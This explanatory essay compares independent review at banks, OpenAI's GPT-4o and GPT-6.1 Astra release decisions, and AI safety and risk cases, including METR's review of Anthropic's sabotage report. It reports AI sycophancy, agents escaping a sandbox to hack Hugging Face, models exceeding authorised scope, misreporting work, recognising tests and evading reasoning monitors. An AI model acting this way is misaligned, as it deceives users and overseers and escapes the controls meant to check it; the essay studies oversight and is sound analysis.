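Using a different model as the critic makes most sense when the likely errors come from the builder's own training and someone can check the objections. For instance, a second model might notice a formula that counts the same revenue twice, and the executive could confirm this in a minute. A different model will help less with a weakness that most models share, such as the tendency to extrapolate share prices that Chen's team found. If she can use only one model, a clean session that is free to approve the case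 is still worth trying for errors that are this easy to check.

Giving the critic different evidence helps most when the mistake is in the information the builder received. If the executive supplies an inflated growth forecast, GPT and Claude may both treat it as fact and disagree only about the price. A critic running on the same model as the builder could do better than either if it could also see from the customer contracts that several large customers are free to leave next year.

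A human critic is most useful when the important facts aren't written down, or when the available models all tend toward the same conclusion. In an acquisition, a former sales manager might know that the target's largest customer stays only because of a friendship with the founder, who plans to leave after the sale. Adding another model to the panel wouldn't uncover that. People also share errors, so a finance director who helped write the forecast is a poor choice to review it, even if she knows the business better than any model.

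People can't check every calculation in AI reports, so the executive might have a second model review the figures and citations, and a person question the premise of the deal. That person should read the target's records before seeing the AI systems' conclusions. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants often abandoned correct answers when the advisers all disagreed with them, and a human critic who begins with two favourable AI reports could likewise drop a valid objection.

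## Independent model review at banks: effective challenge and JPMorgan's 2012 losses

Banks had to decide who should check their mathematical models long before chatbots existed. They use these models to choose whom to lend to and how much risk to take. Banking probably has the oldest written guidance of any industry on separating the people who build such models from those who test them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on testing models in 2000.

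The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the OCC and usually known as SR 11-7, added a broader principle called effective challenge. Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence.

A reviewer has good incentives if she loses nothing by finding fault. The supervisors expected the people testing a model to have no stake in whether it passed and, generally, no responsibility for building or using it. Competence means enough technical knowledge to find the faults, and influence means enough authority and support from senior managers to get them fixed. By these standards, the head of risk in the acquisition example has poor incentives, however competent she is, and an AI critic has no influence unless somebody is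 obliged to answer it.

The guidance describes three parts of thorough validation, its term for testing a model. Reviewers assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, monitor whether the bank is using it as intended, and compare its output with what happened. Developers may do some of this work if an independent party reviews it critically. The supervisors considered validation especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

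### A new risk model at JPMorgan

Less than ten months after the supervisors published this guidance, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that halved one of its main measures of risk. The model belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts.

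Two reports from 2013 give the fullest accounts of what happened, one by the bank's management task force and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The task force's members were investigating their own employer, and Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms didn't make the bank's reviews unbiased while JPMorgan employees were directing them. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee with its own lawyer and expert adviser conducted a separate review and agreed with the substance of the task force's report. Pitt's doubt is reasonable, but the task force was quite critical of how the bank reviewed the model, so its account of that review is probably reliable.

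The measure was value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day, except on the worst 5% of trading days. In mid-January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved raising the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the CIO was hurrying to replace its VaR model.

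The builder was a mathematician in the CIO who had never developed a VaR model before. He reported to the trader who had asked for the new one. Both of them thought the old model overstated the risk, and so did the CIO's market risk staff. They may well have been sincere, but a lower VaR figure would also let the CIO get back under its limit without reducing its positions.

The critic was the bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the CIO. The CIO needed the group's approval to use the model, so the group was also the decider on that question. This gave it more formal power than most of the critics described so far.

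The reviewers noticed that the CIO calculated VaR in a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next, and called the process "error prone". They still approved the model at the end of January, as the temporary limit was about to expire, but required the CIO to automate the calculation. The CIO never did, and the task force found that neither the review group nor the CIO's risk managers followed up. The Senate subcommittee reported that the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million under the new model.

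The task force found that the CIO had pressed for a quick approval. It saw some evidence that the review group had hurried as a result and might have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. The group had also asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual outcomes, and had not examined the results it received closely enough.

### The spreadsheet error and the losses

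One of the spreadsheets contained a serious mistake. To measure how much a rate had moved, it divided the change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change of 10 is 9.5% of the average (105) but only 4.8% of the sum (210). The mistake therefore halved the measured movements, which lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk (2013) reported.

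The spreadsheet mistake may not explain why the figure fell by half when the bank adopted the new model. The builder expected even a correct version to produce a lower number, and the task force couldn't establish when the mistake had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every calculation. The reviewers may therefore have been unable to find it in January.

The traders enlarged their portfolio during the first quarter. On May 10, the bank disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. The bank also returned to the old model, which raised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

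A correct VaR figure might not have prevented this. According to the Senate subcommittee, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, so its managers were used to carrying on after a breach. A senior risk manager in the CIO had also dismissed an estimate, from another of the bank's risk measures, that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Still, with an accurate VaR figure, the bank would have had to choose between reducing the positions and raising the limit again, a choice it avoided by using the lower figure.

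### Which condition failed

The reviewers most clearly lacked influence, although they had the authority to refuse approval. They wanted the spreadsheets automated, but the CIO got immediate approval in return for a promise that nobody enforced, and it went on using the spreadsheets without automation. Under the 2011 definition, an effective challenge must produce changes as well as identify limitations, so this one wasn't effective even where the reviewers were right.

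Incentives are harder to judge. The review group was separate from the model's developer and its users, so it formally met the supervisors' standard. However, its members were under pressure to finish before the limit expired, and a long review would have annoyed colleagues. A reviewer whose bonus doesn't depend on the result may still want to avoid blame for delaying a trading desk. The supervisors recognised that culture also affects incentives, but culture is much harder to check than a reporting line.

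The reviewers were competent enough to identify the manual calculation as a weakness, but their back-testing was poor. The task force's findings don't show whether the reviewers lacked the skill or just the time to test the model properly, but more time would have helped in either case.

The CIO evidently had other internal critics with a duty to check its work, but they were no stronger. Some CIO risk managers didn't consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions. The SEC found in 2013 that the group responsible for checking the prices traders assigned to their positions had also been ineffective.

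### Missing a fault and approving one

A reviewer who misses a faulty formula needs more time, a better test or a second reader. A current AI system might find within minutes that a formula divides by the wrong number. A reviewer who approves a process she has just described as error-prone needs a different kind of help, because she already knows about the problem. An AI critic that told JPMorgan's reviewers about the manual spreadsheets would only have repeated their own finding.

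The second reviewer needs a way to make approval depend on the repair. JPMorgan's reviewers could have set a date on which their approval would lapse unless the CIO had automated the calculation. They could also have required the office to keep running the old model until the calculation was automated, and to apply its limit to the higher of the two models' figures. This would also have reduced the pressure on the reviewers, because a quick approval would no longer have brought the office back under its limit.

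Conditional approval can be reasonable. The old model may have overstated the risk, and a bank that rejected every model with an unfinished spreadsheet would probably have few models to use. Conditional approval becomes dangerous when the builder gets the whole benefit immediately and can postpone the repair. In the acquisition example, an adviser might approve the purchase provided that the company examines the customer contracts. If the chief executive can sign before anyone has read them, the condition mainly protects her reputation rather than the company.

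### What model review can catch

The case for model review rests on ordinary tests, whose results a builder can't change by being persuasive. If a bank's VaR figure is correct, losses should exceed it on about 5% of days, or 12 or 13 days in a trading year of 250. If the figure is half what it should be, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses would exceed it on about 21% of days, or 51 days a year. Over 60 days, a reviewer would expect about 12 such losses instead of 3. A proper back-test should therefore expose the error fairly quickly, even if the reviewer never finds the formula responsible. JPMorgan's mistake may have entered the spreadsheet after the model was approved, so the test would have to continue past that point, as the 2011 guidance recommended.

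JPMorgan's failure shows that the rule can fail at a large bank with specialist staff, but it gives a misleading picture of how often model review works. A $6 billion loss leads to public investigations, while a model that reviewers reject or quietly repair usually leaves no public record. Without figures on these cases, we can't say how often review fails or how much money it saves.

In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued consent orders requiring JPMorgan to take corrective action. The board's committee had already recommended changes that largely matched the conditions for effective challenge. According to JPMorgan Chase, the changes included clearer expectations about the capabilities, standing and independence of risk staff, and more systematic reports to directors on model approval and breaches of important limits. The committee also wanted directors to agree to the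 hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and to be consulted on the officer's pay.

Those last two measures make it harder for an executive to get rid of a critic. The bank also replaced the CIO managers responsible for the losses, recovered pay from those most directly involved, and halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. These penalties came after the bank had lost the money, but they gave executives a reason to listen to critics in future.

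### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

The supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps the idea of effective challenge. Reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance also replaces older documents on credit scoring and on models for complying with anti-money-laundering rules.

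| | Federal Reserve, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets |
| Reviewers | Generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in its approval | Enough independence to remain objective |
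| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The new guidance is also less binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. This could weaken a reviewer's position inside a bank. In 2012, a reviewer who wanted to delay a model could warn that examiners might object. Today she would have to argue that the model itself was unsafe, which is harder when its builders know more about it than she does.

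Supervisors now judge a review by its rigour rather than by the bank's organisational structure. JPMorgan's experience gives some support for this, because having a separate review group didn't guarantee a rigorous review. But separation makes it less likely that a reviewer works for the person who wants the model approved. A bank that relaxed this separation would need another way to protect its reviewers.

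The exclusion of spreadsheet arithmetic would probably not exempt a model like the CIO's, since VaR is a statistical estimate. But a bank might treat the spreadsheets that feed such a model as simple arithmetic and leave them out of the review. The 2011 guidance applied validation to all of a model's components, including its inputs and processing.

The new text also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The supervisors then recommend extra attention to the model's limitations, along with controls such as limits on its use. The CIO would surely have claimed an urgent need in January 2012. Whether this provision would have helped depends on who decides what is urgent, and a trading desk that is over its limit shouldn't make that decision.

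The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can carry out tasks on its own). The supervisors explain that both are new and changing quickly, and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults. If the chief executive in the acquisition example ran a bank, the guidance would apply to the statistical model that estimated the target's loan losses, but not to the chatbot that wrote the case for the acquisition.

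Validating the chatbot in the same way would be difficult. A VaR model produces about 250 daily figures a year to compare with results, while a bank might make one large acquisition in a decade. The supervisors warn that vendors may not give banks the code, data or methods behind their products, so reviewers may have little to examine beyond the chatbot's answers. The new guidance also asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, a principle that would suit an AI builder and an AI critic too.

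There is little public evidence on how banks review generative AI, or on how often their reviewers stop a system that managers want to use. Supervisors are apparently still gathering information themselves. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026), a guide for compliance staff, says the supervisors plan a separate request for information on AI model risk. For now, a bank can let its AI reviewers refuse a system, as JPMorgan's Model Review Group could refuse a model, or it can ask them only for comments.

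## Two release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

AI laboratories face a similar choice when their own testers have doubts about a model that is otherwise ready for release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but the company launched it anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a far more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in internal tests. In both cases, OpenAI's own teams built the model, other employees criticised it, and the company decided whether to release it.

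### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and mainly blamed short-term user feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

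OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

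The combined model then went through several checks:

| Check | What it looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
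| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it launched because users had responded well.

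OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, but that was easier to see afterwards. The testers had said the model felt off without identifying the fault, so OpenAI had nothing specific to fix. It had also released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. Still, before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and then checked whether the model agreed with false statements, as Kompella advises companies to do with their assistants. This would probably have taken days rather than months.

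The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had not only flattered users but also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

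### User approval as a compromised check

The users' response was weak evidence for the launch because OpenAI had just trained the model to win their approval. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both in the new reward signal and as one of the measures in the A/B test. Any flattery the model had learned from those ratings could therefore look like an improvement in the test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". Testing the model on new users doesn't help if they have the same quirks.

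An executive could make the same mistake with her acquisition. She might have a chatbot revise the proposal until her directors liked it, and then treat their approval as evidence that the deal was sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic and that users like 80% of the sound updates. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, and that users and testers make their mistakes independently. The value of the user trial then depends on how often users like sycophantic updates.

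| What the company knows | Chance the update is sycophantic, if users like 30% of such updates | Chance the update is sycophantic, if users like 85% of such updates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| Users liked it | 4% | 11% |
| Users liked it, but testers felt uneasy | 11% | 26% |

A company that believes the middle column will think that the users' approval roughly cancels out the testers' unease. If the last column is correct, the approval means almost nothing and the unease should count nearly in full. The update is still probably sound, at 74%, but a one-in-four chance of a serious fault is a good reason to do another test before giving the model to hundreds of millions of people.

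User trials can still catch other problems, such as a model that has become slow or stopped following instructions. To catch sycophancy, a company needs a measure that can get worse while approval goes up, such as the share of false premises the model corrects.

Some of the changes OpenAI promised would provide this, and others would mostly collect more approval. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Their comments may be more informative than a thumbs-up, but volunteers presumably enjoy flattery too. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help where flattery becomes tiresome or bad advice has visible consequences, but a user who never finds out the advice was bad may stay satisfied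 for years.

OpenAI's most important promise was to give critics more power over launches. Before the April update, it had used tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. It committed to treating these problems, and problems with reliability or personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the GPT-4o update, although somebody would still have had to decide that feeling "slightly off" was serious enough.

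### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a much more serious failure before it considered releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. It then paused training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and better isolated its test environments.

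OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model it released in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

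GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October, in both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* relays the Journal's account that researchers testing the model had flagged it for being more deceptive than its predecessor and for sometimes trying to use external tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done.

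Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. It had improved in other ways, for example by giving up less often on hard tasks. These results may be connected, since a model that persists with a task it can't complete has more chances to break a rule or hide a failure, but OpenAI hasn't established this publicly. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them.

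OpenAI gave up only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra and also released a smaller model from the new generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, as price comparisons in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two other small models published on October 7, includes tests called "Obeying Restrictions" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". These seem close to the faults Jain described, but they may not be the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

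### Why the second warning succeeded

The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, while the researchers testing GPT-6.1 Astra had results they could compare with the previous model's. A decider can more easily act on such results and defend the decision to colleagues who wanted the launch. But numbers don't in general deserve more trust than impressions. In 2025 the numbers favoured the launch, and the testers were right. The 2026 tests were more useful because they measured the faults in question.

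The critics may also have had more power in 2026. The GPT-4o testers were probably competent, since OpenAI described them as experienced model designers. But they lacked what the bank supervisors call influence, because no rule made their doubts a reason to stop the release. By September 2026, OpenAI required models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them internally, and the head of safety systems was explaining a cancellation to the press. These facts don't show who made the final decision, or whether Jain's team could have stopped the release if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wanted it.

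The cost of delay seems to have given OpenAI more reason to postpone the GPT-4o update than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it, so waiting a few weeks would have cost little. GPT-6.1 Astra was a flagship product, and OpenAI cancelled it a day before its annual developer conference. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that safety pauses could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares to the public. However, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a new model to sell. Releasing GPT-6.1 could also have been very expensive if it had led to another break-in just before a share sale.

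That risk was more obvious after the summer. On September 1, the Reuters reporter Seetharaman described "intense safety concerns" around OpenAI following the Hugging Face attack. Another OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database, and the week before the cancellation the company had said it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Altman had also just backed a call for slower AI development. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been hard to explain.

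We can't separate these causes with only two cases, especially since some had a common origin. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to write a better test for overstepping, increased outside pressure, and probably strengthened the safety staff's position. The reforms promised in 2025 may also have mattered, since OpenAI had listed deception among the behaviours that could block a launch. But we don't know whether the company would have kept that promise in a quieter year.

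Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI. The company wrote both GPT-4o post-mortems, and the public account of GPT-6.1 Astra depends heavily on what Jain told the Journal. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the GPT-4o decision as a lesson learned and the Astra decision as proof of high standards. Users showed that the GPT-4o decision was wrong, but nobody outside the company could test whether the Astra decision was right. Other releases may have gone ahead despite similar warnings and caused no visible trouble.

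### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year.

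GPT-6.2 appears to have a version of one of GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, which concerned how the model reports its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 may be much more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a level of dishonesty in November that it had rejected in September.

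The tests may also be getting less reliable. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That seems plausible, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass for the wrong reason, much as GPT-4o did well with users by flattering them. A company could also recreate the 2025 problem by training its models on the same scope test it uses to approve them.

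Outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI lowered its standard. Preferably, a reviewer from outside the company would have run some of those tests.

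## Risk reports at AI laboratories and their reviewers

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra mainly by its own tests, and AI companies normally write the argument that a model is safe when they want to release it. This is practical because nobody outside the company knows as much about how it trained the model or which safeguards are running. But the company earns money from the release, so it has the same conflict of interest as a strategy director whose bonus depends on the acquisition. Anthropic has published several of these arguments since 2025, and its own staff and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have published criticism of some of them.

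### Safety cases and risk cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Defence, aerospace and self-driving car companies already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective (such as keeping risk below a certain level), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. The developer writes the safety case, and somebody else, often a regulator, assesses it.

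*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work for advanced AI. The developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. It would describe its AI systems and their setting, list unacceptable outcomes, and argue that none of them is likely, first for each part of the system alone and then for the parts acting together.

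They compare the possible arguments that an AI model is safe to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company may promise that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference would mean taking another AI system's word that a model is safe, which would bring back the problem of shared errors, especially if the system and the model came from the same laboratory.

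Clymer and colleagues take their main worry about safety cases from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that these arguments often leave out important threats and that assessors may not notice. Suppose a developer lists nine ways its model could cause a catastrophe and correctly estimates the chance of each at 0.01%. The total is about 0.09%, just under a threshold of 0.1%. If a tenth way that nobody listed has a 1% chance, the real total is about eleven times the threshold. A reviewer could check all nine estimates, find no errors and approve the model.

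Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person before the evaluators decide. They model this process on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss a product, largely on the public record, and hold a formal vote. They also suggest that regulators fund the experts, so that at least as much skilled work goes into the risk case as into the safety case, which would also keep the critic from depending on the builder for money.

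I think this is a good proposal, but someone would be assigned to write the risk case, so its existence alone would be little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The risk case would be useful if it named the tenth way and gave the evaluators enough detail to check it.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The idea of a risk case comes from an aircraft accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government and found, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The ministry was therefore both a builder of the case and the decider, and QinetiQ was the critic.

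The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but it was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. The ministry accepted BAE Systems' work with little review, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, and Haddon-Cave regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". QinetiQ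 was called the independent adviser, but that didn't help much because it didn't challenge what everyone else took for granted.

Thirty years of flying is evidence that an aircraft is safe, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures than people tend to think. A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year has a 55% chance of going 30 years without one. The people writing the safety case needed to look for a fire risk that the aircraft's history couldn't rule out, and they had little reason to look if they already believed the aircraft was safe.

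Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", presumably because the ministry had left so much of the thinking to a contractor. A presentation by the military aviation regulator, UK MAA (2014), records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

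The rejection probably mattered less than it seems, because under Haddon-Cave's proposal the builder would still have written the document, only with a title that emphasised danger. Clymer and colleagues kept the name but assigned the writing to someone other than the builder.

### Anthropic's first sabotage risk report

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on October 28, 2025. The report examines whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, defined as harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

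They called the document a risk report because a safety case would imply that they had met a level of risk set in advance, and they claimed only to describe the existing level. This is more honest, but it makes a critic's job harder. A reviewer can tell a developer that it hasn't met a threshold of 0.1%, but it's much less clear what would count as failing when the conclusion is "very low" and there is no threshold.

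The report was about 60 pages long and took six months to produce. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that most of the later work was finding out what would happen if the model misbehaved: who would notice, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The report contains a separate argument for each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself.

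Writing the case exposed some problems before any critic saw it. Bowman mentions a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes. The authors had also planned to argue independently that the model wasn't capable of sabotage, that it didn't intend it, and that it would be caught, but they found that none of the three arguments was strong enough alone. At least when she isn't trying to sell anything, a builder who has to write down every step can evidently find some of her own gaps.

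No release depended on the report, because Opus 4 had already come out in May. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for more dangerous models, for which its policy would require such an argument. The authors and both groups of reviewers were therefore free to be frank, which they might find harder a week before a launch.

### What the reviewers saw

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal team's review. The team had the same information as the authors, checked their facts and redid parts of the analysis. According to Bowman, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Its members work for Anthropic, so in principle their incentives are worse than those of METR, which had no financial relationship with the company.

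METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's access in unusual detail. METR received the full text on August 20, including the passages that Anthropic planned to remove before publication. It also received the internal team's draft review and samples of data from earlier tests. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

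METR then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm in writing, including that the company knew of no special reason why the model's test results would be misleading. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which would make a false answer riskier because someone who knew better might object. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no relevant complaints.

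Anthropic initially indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it acts. The company partly relies on reading that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and a model under such pressure may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged that "internal miscommunications" had become clear only because of METR's questions (Anthropic, 2025).

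I find this the most persuasive part of the exercise. The authors had consulted much of the company and the internal reviewers had full access, but the mistake remained until METR, an outsider, asked for a specific fact in writing. This was the sort of question Haddon-Cave thought QinetiQ should have asked, and METR could ask it without building an opposing case or understanding the model better than its developers did.

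METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for the model. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished its review.

That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, but one interview can't rule out much. If one employee in five knew that an answer was wrong and was willing to say so, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten such interviews would have an 89% chance. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, perhaps because people with doubts are more eager to talk or more afraid to.

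### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, and that this also applied to the later Opus 4.1. It was less satisfied with some of the reasoning:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | METR's most serious objection |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agree | Only minor ones |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree | Bad intentions might never appear in its written reasoning |
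| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agree | It may recognise tests more easily than Anthropic thinks |
| Its deployment adds very little catastrophic risk | Agree | Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage |

METR classed all three objections to the lower rows as significant, meaning they created real uncertainty but didn't overturn the conclusion. It was reassured mainly by experience with earlier models and by how limited Opus 4 still was. Anthropic also included the model's similarity to earlier ones in its case.

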